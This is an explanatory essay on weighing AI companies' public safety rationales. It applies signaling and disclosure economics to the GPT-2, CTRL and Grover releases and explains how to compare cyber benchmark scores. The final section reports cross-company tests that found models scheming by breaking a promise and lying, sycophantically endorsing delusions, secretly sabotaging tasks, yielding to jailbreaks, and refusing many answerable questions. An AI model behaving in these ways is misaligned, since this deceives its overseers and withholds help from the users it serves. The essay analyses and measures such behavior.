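# How to judge the safety reasons that rival AI companies give for opposite choices

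## What a public safety reason is, and why rival companies give opposite ones

A few companies build the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini; and Meta. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France compete with them. Each company largely decides for itself who may use a new model, how much to publish about it and who may test it, and each tends to defend its decision on safety grounds. A *safety rationale* is the safety reason a company gives in public for a choice about release, disclosure or testing. For instance, when Anthropic confined Claude Mythos Preview to a small set of partners in April 2026, its rationale was that the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. The programmer Willison (2026) found this reason convincing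 in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Rival companies often make opposite choices and each cite safety. Some disagree about who should get a model. Under general release, anyone with an account can use it, while under *restricted release*, the company gives it only to chosen or vetted users. A company that restricts a model will usually argue that this keeps a dangerous tool from attackers, and a company that offers it to anyone with an account will argue that defenders need the tool too.

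Companies also disagree about whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify *open weights*. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have published many of theirs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control. Supporters of open weights say that wide scrutiny finds faults and that no single firm should own the technology. Critics reply that nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

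A company also decides how much detail to put in a *system card*, or model card, the document it publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules meant to stop harmful use. A detailed card lets outsiders check the company's work, but it may also help someone defeat the safeguards. Finally, the company generally decides how much access to give an *outside evaluator*, an organization other than the developer that tests the models or reviews the safety claims. Examples include the British government's AI Security Institute and the American nonprofit METR. The developer sometimes also has a say in what the evaluator publishes.

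### True and self-serving at once

Suppose a company announces, "We are holding back our new model because it finds security flaws faster than software makers can repair them." An evaluator with access to the model could count the flaws it finds in a fixed set of programs in a week, and the makers of those programs know how long their repairs take. The announcement therefore contains a *checkable claim*, a statement for which we can name the evidence that would show it false and who could obtain that evidence.

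The announcement is also very good publicity. It will lead investors to think the model is exceptionally strong and government officials to think the company is careful. *Positioning* means statements that mainly serve to improve a company's standing with customers, investors, staff or governments. Such statements may still be true. If the evaluator's count matches what the company said, the announcement is accurate, and it is just as good for business as it was before anyone checked.

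Judging whether a company is honest helps little, because a sincere company can be wrong about its own model's flaws and a cynical one can be right. It is more useful to sort the company's claims by whether others can check them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made much the same distinction for ordinary sellers. A diamond seller can state the weight of a stone, and anyone with a scale can check it. A doctor can say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody can check that, mainly because "best" has no settled meaning. An AI company's claim that a model is "our most responsible release yet" is hard to check for the same reason.

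### Why honest companies can disagree

Two companies can honestly give opposite safety reasons if their models differ. A model that can break into a bank's network unaided calls for different handling from one that writes a passable phishing email, and two equally capable models can differ in how well their safeguards hold. This kind of disagreement is the easiest to settle, at least in principle, because a tester with access to both models could run the same tests on each.

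Rival companies may also agree on what the models can do but estimate the threat differently. Suppose a release brings a benefit of 10 unless it leads to a disaster, which does harm of 500 on the same scale. The release has an expected net benefit of about 5 if the chance of disaster is 1 percent, but an expected net harm of about 5 if the chance is 3 percent. Two careful teams could easily estimate 1 percent and 3 percent, since there is no long record of such disasters, and so make opposite choices while agreeing about everything else.

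Different views about power also contribute to the disagreement. People who mainly fear that a few firms, or the governments able to pressure them, will hold tools nobody else has will want model weights published, while people who worry more about a lone attacker will want a company to be able to cut off that person's access. Evidence can help establish how much an attacker would gain, but no test can determine which fear should take priority.

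Companies also differ in their tolerance for mistakes they cannot undo. A developer can withdraw or repair a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. So even two companies that agree on the 1 percent might choose differently. One might go ahead with the release because the expected gain is positive, while the other gives up some of that gain to keep the option of changing its mind. That option is worth more if the company expects to know much more in six months. Waiting can also do permanent harm. If attackers steal a hospital's patient records through a flaw the model would have caught, the patients cannot get their privacy back.

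A company's stated view often matches its commercial interest. That is a reason to examine the view more closely, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong. Outsiders have to judge the claims of a company that knows more than they do and has a stake in the answer. Economists have studied this situation since the 1970s, and three of their ideas are useful here.

### Cheap talk

A message is *cheap talk* if the sender loses nothing by sending it, is not bound by it, and no one else can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a listener who must act on the sender's report. In the model, the sender in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the listener learns more when their interests are closer.

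In a made-up example, a regulator wants to set the strictness of its rules, on a scale from 0 to 100, to match how dangerous a model is, and it considers every level of danger equally likely. The company knows the true level and wants the rules to be 10 points stricter than that, perhaps because strict rules hurt its smaller rivals more. If the regulator believed exact figures, a company whose model was at 50 would report 60. If the regulator learned to subtract 10, the company would report 70, so the regulator can't rely on exact figures.

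A company can still have reason to report truthfully if its message is rough. Suppose it says "low" for anything under 30 and "high" for anything over it, and the regulator responds with the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. A company whose model stands at exactly 30 wants strictness of 40, which is 25 points from either response, so it gains nothing by choosing one message over the other. A company below 30 prefers the lower response, and one above 30 prefers the higher.

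If the company instead wants rules 10 points too lax, the same arithmetic moves the dividing line to 70. "High" then means somewhere between 70 and 100, whereas from the first company it meant somewhere between 30 and 100, though neither company has lied. If a company's wishes differ from the regulator's by 25 points or more, the regulator can't rely on even this rough message and learns nothing from talk. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, full revelation is possible when the two sides' interests are identical, and talk conveys no information when they are directly opposed.

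### Costly signals

An outsider can learn more about whether a company's claim is true from an action that would have cost the company more if the claim were false. The classic treatment, *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), describes two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer who cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, a less productive worker who studies for 1.5 units keeps only 0.5, and does better to skip school and take the 1. A more productive worker who studies that much keeps 1.25, which beats the 1 for not studying. The employer can now tell the groups apart, even though schooling makes nobody more productive in this example. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would have worked, so the amount spent on education is partly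 convention.

Expense alone does not produce this result. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Lost revenue is likewise only weak evidence that an AI company's safety claim is true, though people often take it as proof of sincerity. A company that holds back a model would give up much the same sales if the model were harmless. Letting an outside evaluator test freely and publish whatever it finds comes closer to Spence's condition, because this is much riskier for a company whose safeguards fail than for one whose safeguards work.

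Long, careful documents used to be a credible signal of quality because weak providers found them hard to imitate. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services such as legal advice, argues that this is no longer true because generative AI has made persuasive documents nearly free to produce. It says providers can still signal quality through commitments tied to outcomes, such as an indemnity they must pay if the work fails. The argument seems to apply to safety documents too. The model card for Claude Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, but its length is no evidence either way about what it contains. Promises to pay also have limits. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) observes that warranties often cover narrow matters such as complete failure. The damage from a serious AI accident could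 also exceed what the company could pay.

### Verifiable disclosure, and what silence means

The third idea applies when a speaker can stay silent but cannot lie, because others can check whatever it discloses. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes this case and cheap talk as the two ends of a continuum, and company statements about AI fall all along it.

Grossman's example is a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted. If the box has no label, a sensible buyer concludes that it is empty, since a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller can foresee that buyers will assume the worst the label allows, and so does best to disclose everything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News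 and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts but not misreport them, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". Milgrom's conditions were that communication is free and that the buyer can detect that something is missing.

The result weakens quickly when disclosure costs money. In the apple example, suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and a label costs the seller as much as 10 apples are worth. Sellers with more than 20 apples will label their boxes, and the rest won't. An unlabeled box then holds 10 apples on average, so a seller with exactly 20 would do equally well with or without a label. Buyers can no longer assume that an unlabeled box is empty. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes on such models, gives the general rule that the higher the cost, the better the news has to be before a firm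 discloses it.

Jiang also covers sellers who may have nothing to disclose. If there is an even chance that the seller never counted the apples, and labels are again free, the dividing line is about 41 apples. Buyers also value an unlabeled box at about 41 apples, rather than at zero as extreme skepticism would imply, because they can't tell sellers with poor boxes from sellers who never counted.

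An AI company may report no result because it never ran a test, or it may have run one and have good grounds for keeping the details back. Lecture slides by Zhu define disclosure cost as the harm to a firm's prospects when competitors or others use the information, and note that the standard model assumes this cost is the same whatever the news is. That assumption looks wrong for dangerous capabilities. A precise account of how a model broke into a system may help attackers, especially if the method works well. A conscientious company therefore has the strongest reason to withhold details when its findings are most alarming, and to outsiders its silence looks the same as that of a company with something to hide.

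The theory also depends on the audience being skeptical of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which senders disclosed favorable information and hid the rest, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Sometimes a whole industry has reason to keep quiet. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose long-term harm, including any whose cigarettes did less of it, because the news would have cut demand for every brand. Forcing disclosure also has a risk, because a drug company that must publish every finding about side effects may run fewer studies.

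How much a company's silence reveals depends on the company. Starting in 2023, the White House collected voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen of the signatories and credited five with reporting safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An extreme skeptic would assume the other eleven had the worst possible results. That would be a strange conclusion about Adobe or Salesforce, which mainly sell software to designers and offices and may never have had a dangerous capability to test for. The paper recommends that future commitments fit the roles companies play. The skeptic's inference is stronger for a company that trains its own large models, has the staff to test them, and could publish a score without publishing the method behind it.

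## Split the statement into claims and ask what would check each

A safety rationale usually combines several claims, and some tend to be much better supported than others, so the first step in judging it is to separate them. A dispute from 2019 is useful for practice because three groups with similar text generators each made a different choice and explained it in writing, and enough time has passed to see how most of their claims turned out.

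### Three groups, three choices

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI published a version about 8 percent of that size and held back the full model, the training code and the data. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was concerned that people would use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed misleading news, impersonation, fake social media posts, and spam and phishing as possible misuses. It conceded that some other researchers could rebuild the model, and it called the decision an experiment that it was not sure was right. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

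The software company Salesforce published all of its model CTRL at once in September 2019. It had 1.63 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-2. The paper, *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), starts from the principle that openness and replicability are central to science, and adds that self-imposed moratoriums had a poor historical record of governing technologies with both good and harmful uses. Salesforce took other precautions instead. Before the release, experts at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups, reviewed it, and the team worked through scenarios of malicious use. The download came with a code of conduct, which the paper admits has no legal force, and an email address where users could report what they were doing with the model.

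Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI chose a partial release for Grover, a model that writes fake news articles on request and can also detect them. Its largest version was about the size of GPT-2. In June 2019 the team published the code and the smaller versions, and it gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied. The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, an essay by Rowan Zellers, who helped make the model, gives three reasons. Such models could not yet do significant damage, because they wrote imperfectly and needed a lot of human direction. Anyone with $35,000 could train one. And researchers could not build good defenses without the model itself. On September 17 the team stopped requiring applications and let anyone download the largest version, because other large models were public by then.

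### The procedure

The idea of checkable claims comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which calls them "verifiable claims". The report grew out of a workshop held two months after the GPT-2 announcement, and Brundage and some of his co-authors had worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* points out that passengers trust an aircraft because of the technology, norms, laws and institutions behind it, not because of the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

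Brundage and colleagues list promises a developer might make. One of the more precise is "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified". An auditor with the protocols and the access logs could catch a breach. The vaguest is a promise to act in line with society's interests, and it is hard to say what would break it. Brundage and colleagues also concede that not all important claims can be verified, and that certainty comes in degrees, which professional auditors express as levels of assurance.

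For an outsider, the procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the exact words, with the date and the document.
2. Separate the claims, so that each could be true while the others are false.
3. Write beside each claim what would show it to be false. If nothing would, write that down too.
4. Name who could find out, and what access or money they would need.

Copying the statement's exact words prevents a lot of confusion. People often remember OpenAI as having called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", and the Grover essay puts that phrase in quotation marks, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't contain it. Anyone who tries to refute the phrase is arguing against a much more confident statement than the one OpenAI made.

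When OpenAI released the full model in November, it wrote that it had continued with its "original staged release plan". The February announcement contains no such plan, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. The term "staged release" first appears in an update from May, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's stance. The change may well have been sensible, but someone who read only the November post would credit OpenAI with more foresight than the record supports.

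For example, OpenAI made two claims about its GPT-2 strategy, that it "limits the initial set of organizations" able to reproduce and publish the model, and that it gives the field more time for discussion. The first claim would be false if people without unusual resources or expertise could quickly rebuild GPT-2. The second could still be true in that case, because even a few months' delay leaves time for discussion.

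### Five kinds of claim

Once the claims are separate, it helps to sort them by what it would take to check them.

Some claims can be checked against the *public record*. Anyone can confirm that OpenAI promised a further public discussion in six months and published one in August. Salesforce called CTRL the largest publicly released language model to date, which a download page for a larger one would have refuted. A company has little reason to get such easily checked claims wrong, so getting them right is weak evidence that it can be trusted on harder questions.

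Other claims are *reproducible by outsiders*, who need skill and perhaps money but nobody's permission. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) reported in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that their model Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92 percent accuracy, against 73 percent for the best other detectors. Anyone with the models can rerun the test. Outsiders can also check the paper's figures against each other. The 73 percent comes from the abstract, but the results table gives about 70 percent for the best rival against the largest Grover. The difference doesn't change the conclusion, but it is a reason to take numbers from the table.

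A third kind of claim is *checkable only with inside access*. Until August, nearly every claim about how the full GPT-2 behaved was of this kind, since very few people outside OpenAI had a model like it. OpenAI gave access to research partners, including Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. That was much better than nothing, but OpenAI chose the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) notes that auditors in a staged release might fear losing early access if they share unflattering results, and suggests that a neutral board decide who gets access. Salesforce's outside review also belongs here, because the CTRL paper reports that the review took place but not what the reviewers advised.

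Predictions are *checkable only later*. A useful prediction specifies roughly when something will happen, how much of it there will be, and how anyone would notice. OpenAI's list of possible misuses had no dates or quantities, so no period without those misuses, however long, could have strictly refuted it.

Finally, some claims are *judgements of value*. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that AI research can progress sustainably only if researchers consider the impact and misuse of what they release. Salesforce gave more weight to openness. Facts about misuse are relevant to this disagreement but cannot settle it.

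A claim can move from one kind to another. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, outsiders became able to reproduce claims about its behavior. Reproduction also gets cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who took about three hours and spent roughly $73 to train a model that beat GPT-2 on a combined score from 22 tests. Training the original cost about $43,000.

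### How the claims about GPT-2 fared

The argument over GPT-2 depended mainly on six claims. The evidence on them comes mainly from OpenAI's posts from August and November 2019 and from *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, who rebuilt the model at Brown University.

| Claim | Kind | What would show it false | Who could find out | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers find the text convincing | Inside access at first, later reproducible | Readers rate it far below real news | Cornell, later any survey team | Held up: 6.91 out of 10 for credibility (OpenAI) |
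| People can tune it for abuse | Inside access at first, later reproducible | Tuning on extremist texts gives no usable propaganda | Middlebury, later anyone with the model | Held up as a claim about what is possible (OpenAI) |
| Detection is imperfect | Reproducible | A detector that almost never errs, even on text from altered models | Any research group with sample texts | Held up: detection rate of about 95 percent (OpenAI) |
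| Others will soon replicate it | Reproducible | Competent groups try and fail | Anyone with about $50,000 of computing | Held up within about six months (Gokaslan and colleagues) |
| Misuse will follow | Checkable only later | Years of wide use under good monitoring, with no misuse | Online platforms, investigators, researchers | Unsettled: no strong evidence by November 2019 (OpenAI) |
| Restraint sets a useful norm | Public record for "sets a norm", value for "useful" | Other developers ignore the example | Anyone | Mixed: some followed it, Salesforce did not |

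On credibility, OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. However, a person had picked some of the samples from the model's output, to imitate how a disinformation team would work. The result therefore shows that a person using GPT-2 could produce convincing articles, but it doesn't show that the model's typical output was convincing.

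By November OpenAI was using the same line of research to argue for release. The medium model, with 355 million parameters, scored 6.07 for credibility, the 774-million model 6.72, and the full model 6.91. The last step added only 0.19 points, and the 774-million model had been public since August. OpenAI said that the small increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. The evidence still supported the claim that readers find the text convincing, but that claim no longer gave much reason to withhold the full model.

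The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that the resulting models could generate propaganda for each ideology. They didn't test the separate claim that extremist groups would bother to do this.

The worry about detection can be justified even at a detection rate of 95 percent, because most of the flagged posts may still be by people. Suppose a website receives 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, and a detector is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds. It flags 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so only about one flag in six is correct. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it would flag about 100 machine-written posts and 10 human ones. OpenAI judged 95 percent too low for a detector to work alone and thought a working system would probably need between 99.9 and 99.99 percent.

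The replication at Brown weakened OpenAI's case the most. Gokaslan and colleagues reported that two master's students with no experience in language modeling had matched many of the original results, using computing worth about $50,000. They wrote that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate, which isn't quite fair, because OpenAI had said from the start that others could replicate it. But OpenAI had also said that its strategy would limit who did so first, and if two master's students could do it, the strategy wasn't limiting the field by much. The students did have help. Google provided the computing, and Grover's makers had published code that the students could adapt, which made OpenAI's decision to withhold its model less effective.

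On the other hand, OpenAI said in August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. Some of those groups were presumably just protecting their own work, but this is at least consistent with a norm of restraint. Hugging Face, which builds language tools, had decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, and the start-up AI21 Labs had released only a smaller variant of its own generator. The Brown team published its model later that month, and Salesforce published one in September.

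Staged release survived in a weaker form. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some researchers still recommended it. It also reports that Stability AI tried a version of it in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered access to a hosted model. So OpenAI did influence other developers, though not reliably. Whether that influence was useful depends on how one weighs the extra months against the research that outsiders could not do in the meantime.

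### Why the absence of misuse doesn't settle the matter

In November 2019 OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence about whether the caution was necessary, because OpenAI could have found the same thing if the caution was unnecessary or if it had worked.

For most of the period, very few people had the full-size model, so we would expect to see no misuse of it whether or not it was dangerous. The smaller versions were public, and so were the Brown replica and CTRL by the end, but a few months is a short time for spammers or propagandists to take up a new tool. OpenAI also admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. Machine-written propaganda is hardest to count when it succeeds, because readers then take it for human writing.

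A lack of reported misuse is stronger evidence that a model is safe if observers were likely to notice any misuse. Suppose 50 of 100 models are dangerous, and observers have a 40 percent chance of spotting misuse of a dangerous one within nine months. They would catch about 20, leaving 80 models with a clean record, of which 30 are dangerous. Nine months without reported misuse would therefore lower the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only from 50 to about 38 percent. If observers had a 90 percent chance of spotting misuse, the estimate would fall to about 9 percent. So when no misuse has been reported, it helps to ask how hard people looked and whether they were in a position to see it.

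Even perfect monitoring would not show whether the decision was right when OpenAI made it. A team that puts the chance of disaster at 3 percent expects nothing to happen 97 times in 100, so withholding may still have been reasonable if nothing happens, provided the harm would have been large enough. One case does little to distinguish an estimate of 3 percent from an estimate of 1 percent, but a long series of forecasts could, which is a good reason to write them down.

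It is fairer to ask in advance what would change the company's mind. OpenAI partly answered this in August, when it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could alter its plan to release the full one. But it did not say which findings would be enough. When Middlebury then showed that extremists could tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda, OpenAI released the full model anyway. That may have been right, but without a stated threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the finding fell short of OpenAI's standard or OpenAI had no standard.

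Jack Clark, who helped write the February announcement and later moved to Anthropic, recalled in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that OpenAI had used the model to make "some very confident claims" about safety and policy. In a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he argues that well-founded forecasts of harm do eventually come true, but that forecasters have a poor record on timing, scale and severity. He calls this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy now. If he is right, the claim that "misuse will follow" can be true and still be a weak reason for withholding a particular model in a particular year.

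### Two common mistakes

One mistake is to judge the whole statement by its weakest claim. Within a day of the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic researchers had reacted largely negatively, and that critics saw no reason for withholding the model except to attract media attention. A desire for publicity wouldn't make the safety claims false. The Brown replication, which appeared six months later, didn't refute the whole rationale either, because it has no bearing on whether readers believe the text, whether detectors catch it, or whether extremists can tune the model.

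Some weak claims do undermine the conclusion, though. A reader can test a claim by removing it and checking whether the decision still follows from the rest. OpenAI's case for withholding would have been about as strong without its remark about spam. It depended more on the claim that withholding keeps the model from at least some people who would misuse it. If anyone who wants the model can get an equivalent within weeks, withholding does little good, however convincing the model's text is. In 2019, getting an equivalent took about six months and $50,000, which would have deterred a casual spammer but probably not a government.

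The opposite mistake is to accept a vague claim because a precise one next to it is correct. Grover's 92 percent accuracy is a real result, but the detector had trained on 5,000 of the generator's articles. Smaller versions of Grover did worse against the largest one, with accuracies of about 80 and 71 percent. This is good evidence that defenders need access to a strong model. The abstract also claims that the result demonstrates the importance of "public release of strong generators". But the result doesn't show that the release had to be public, because the team could have given the model only to researchers and online platforms. It did roughly that with the largest version for the first few months.

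Readers could make the same mistake with Salesforce's paper. Anyone could confirm that CTRL was available in full, that it came with a code of conduct, and that the email address existed. The paper presents that address as part of a plan to monitor how people use the model, including harmful uses. But someone using CTRL to generate spam would not write in, though a student who had built something useful with it might well do so. The team also promised "active observations", but it did not say what it would observe or how.

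## Compare test results across companies without being misled

Grover's makers could compare their detector with its rivals because one team ran all of them. AI companies mostly test their own models, each in its own way. If one company reports that its new model succeeds at 72 percent of hacking tasks and a rival reports 10 percent for its own, the two models could still be equally good at hacking.

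Even finding two figures for the same thing takes work, because developers name the sections of their documentation differently. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) counted 947 different section names, 52 of them for evaluation, in the documentation of five leading models and 100 other model cards.

### What has to match

A company saves many versions of a model during training, and two of these *checkpoints* can share a name. This caused confusion in 2026, when some people argued that Claude Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and gave one reason for the disagreement. Some of the published scores came from an early checkpoint that was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger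 one in April.

The safeguards have to match too. If one company tests with its filters on and another with them off, the first will probably report fewer harmful answers even if the models are identical. Both tests are useful. Testing with the filters on shows what an ordinary customer could get from the model, and testing with them off shows what someone could get after defeating them.

Tools can matter even more. SimpleQA, a factual quiz, is almost trivial for current models with web browsing and difficult without it (OpenAI, 2025). A model also does better if it can work for longer, so testers set a budget in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Unequal budgets are sometimes harmless. When Epoch AI compared models on the AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, it used only runs with a budget of 100 million tokens, except for the old GPT-4o, which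 had 10 million. GPT-4o had stopped improving long before it reached its limit, so a bigger budget would not have helped.

Testers may also count success differently. In CyberGym, a model has to crash a program by exploiting a particular known flaw, and the crash doesn't count if it also happens in the repaired version. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74 percent under this rule. If any crash counts, leading models succeed at least 95 percent of the time, according to Anthropic. The security company XBOW publishes the odds of success instead of the success rate. When a model's success rate rises from 80 to 90 percent, its odds rise from 4 to 9, which sounds like a much bigger change.

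Finally, the test must still be hard enough. On a *saturated benchmark*, leading models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The real maximum can be well below 100 percent. In ExploitGym, models try to take control of software through 898 known flaws, but its makers estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow this. Epoch AI therefore treats 65 percent as full marks, so a score of 52 percent counts as four fifths of the maximum. Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to saturated, which made the two models look more alike than they were.

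### One attempt or twelve

Some testers give a model one attempt at each task, and others give it several and count the task as solved if any attempt works. One attempt is usually written as *pass@1*, and twelve as pass@12. Most of the cyber benchmarks in Epoch AI's review use pass@1, but OpenAI reports pass@12 for its hacking puzzles and pass@16 for its simulated networks. Anthropic reports pass@8 for attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that control cryptocurrency.

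Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt. The chance that it fails twelve times in a row is 0.9^12, or about 28 percent, so it succeeds at least once in twelve attempts about 72 percent of the time. With eight attempts it would be 57 percent, and with sixteen, 81 percent. A rival's model that succeeds 30 percent of the time on a single attempt is three times as reliable, but it looks worse when its 30 percent is compared with the first company's 72 percent.

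A score from one attempt per task can be converted into a score from twelve only if every task is equally hard for the model and each attempt is independent. In that case, a model that scores 10 percent on one attempt would score about 72 percent with twelve. But if it always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, it still scores 10 percent with twelve. If it has a 20 percent chance on half the tasks and no chance on the others, it reaches about 47 percent. Only results for the individual tasks would narrow down where the score falls between 10 and 72 percent.

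Details of the scoring method can also change a result. OpenAI says it runs each puzzle 16 times and records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is one attempt. If this means the most favorable 12 of the 16, one success in any of the 16 attempts is enough to pass, and the model in the example would score 81 percent instead of 72.

The result of many attempts is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the result of a single attempt is more relevant when the first failure sets off an alarm. A company has a reason to report the many-attempt result if it wants its model to seem formidable, and the single-attempt result if it wants to reassure people.

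### How much could be chance

Suppose company A's model solves 6 of 20 tasks and company B's solves 3 of the same 20. Because 20 tasks are a small sample, and a different 20 might have favored B, this result wouldn't be enough to support an announcement by A that its model is twice as good.

A *confidence interval* is the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. Statisticians usually calculate it so that, over many such studies, about 95 percent of the intervals contain the true rate. By one standard method, the interval is 15 to 52 percent for A and 5 to 36 percent for B, so the models might well be equally good. If they had solved 60 and 30 of 200 tasks, the intervals would be 24 to 37 percent and 11 to 21 percent, and the evidence that A is better would be much stronger.

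A score of zero also has a confidence interval. A model that solves 14 percent of tasks in the long run will fail all of a random 20 about one time in twenty. A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so it would be just as narrow if the company had tested the wrong checkpoint.

Epoch AI estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. It estimated 3 months for GPT-5.5, with an interval of 1 to 5. Both models were probably ahead, but the 7-month figure is too uncertain to repeat as if it were a measurement.

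### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and OpenAI announced the results on August 27. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Each company also tested its own models for comparison. Only the Claude models, o3 and o4-mini could reason at length before answering.

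The testers reached the models through the companies' APIs, the connections that software developers use. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, though OpenAI doesn't list which ones. The models kept their safety training. As Heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* points out, the testers were using GPT, not ChatGPT, so the results don't describe what an ordinary user would have experienced.

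OpenAI tested whether models put the operator's instructions before a user's, whether they resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal), how often they invent facts, and whether they scheme, for example by breaking a promise and then lying about it. Anthropic focused more on what models do when they have an opportunity to cause harm. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's half, describes thousands of simulated conversations run by Claude-based agents, along with hand-built fictional scenarios. An automated investigator also examined each model 50 times, in sessions of about 100 turns.

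| Behavior | Tester | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above the Claude models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly below |
| Answering factual questions without the web | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70 percent; o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more errors |
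| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did worse |
| Helping with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models |
| Sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) | Anthropic | Some in every model; Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 most often endorsed users' delusions |
| Refusing without good reason | Anthropic | o3 about 4 percent of extreme cases, Sonnet 4 under 1 percent |
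| Secretly sabotaging a task | Anthropic | Claude models succeeded most, mainly because they were more capable in general |

The two sets of refusal figures seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. OpenAI asked difficult factual questions and didn't let the models look anything up, so a refusal often meant that the model didn't know the answer. Anthropic used extreme scenarios and counted the refusals it considered inappropriate. Someone could therefore quote a correct figure to show either that Claude refuses more than o3 or that it refuses less.

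Two companies can also use the same result on factual questions to claim that their own model is better. On SimpleQA, OpenAI found that o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but the Claude models refused far more often. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another refuses 10 and gets 45 right and 45 wrong. The first company can say its model makes a third as many errors, and the second can say its model gives three times as many correct answers. A model that refuses more isn't necessarily more accurate on the questions it answers. Sonnet 4 refused 81 percent of the music questions and got only a quarter of the rest right, whereas Opus 4 refused 62 percent and got half of the rest right.

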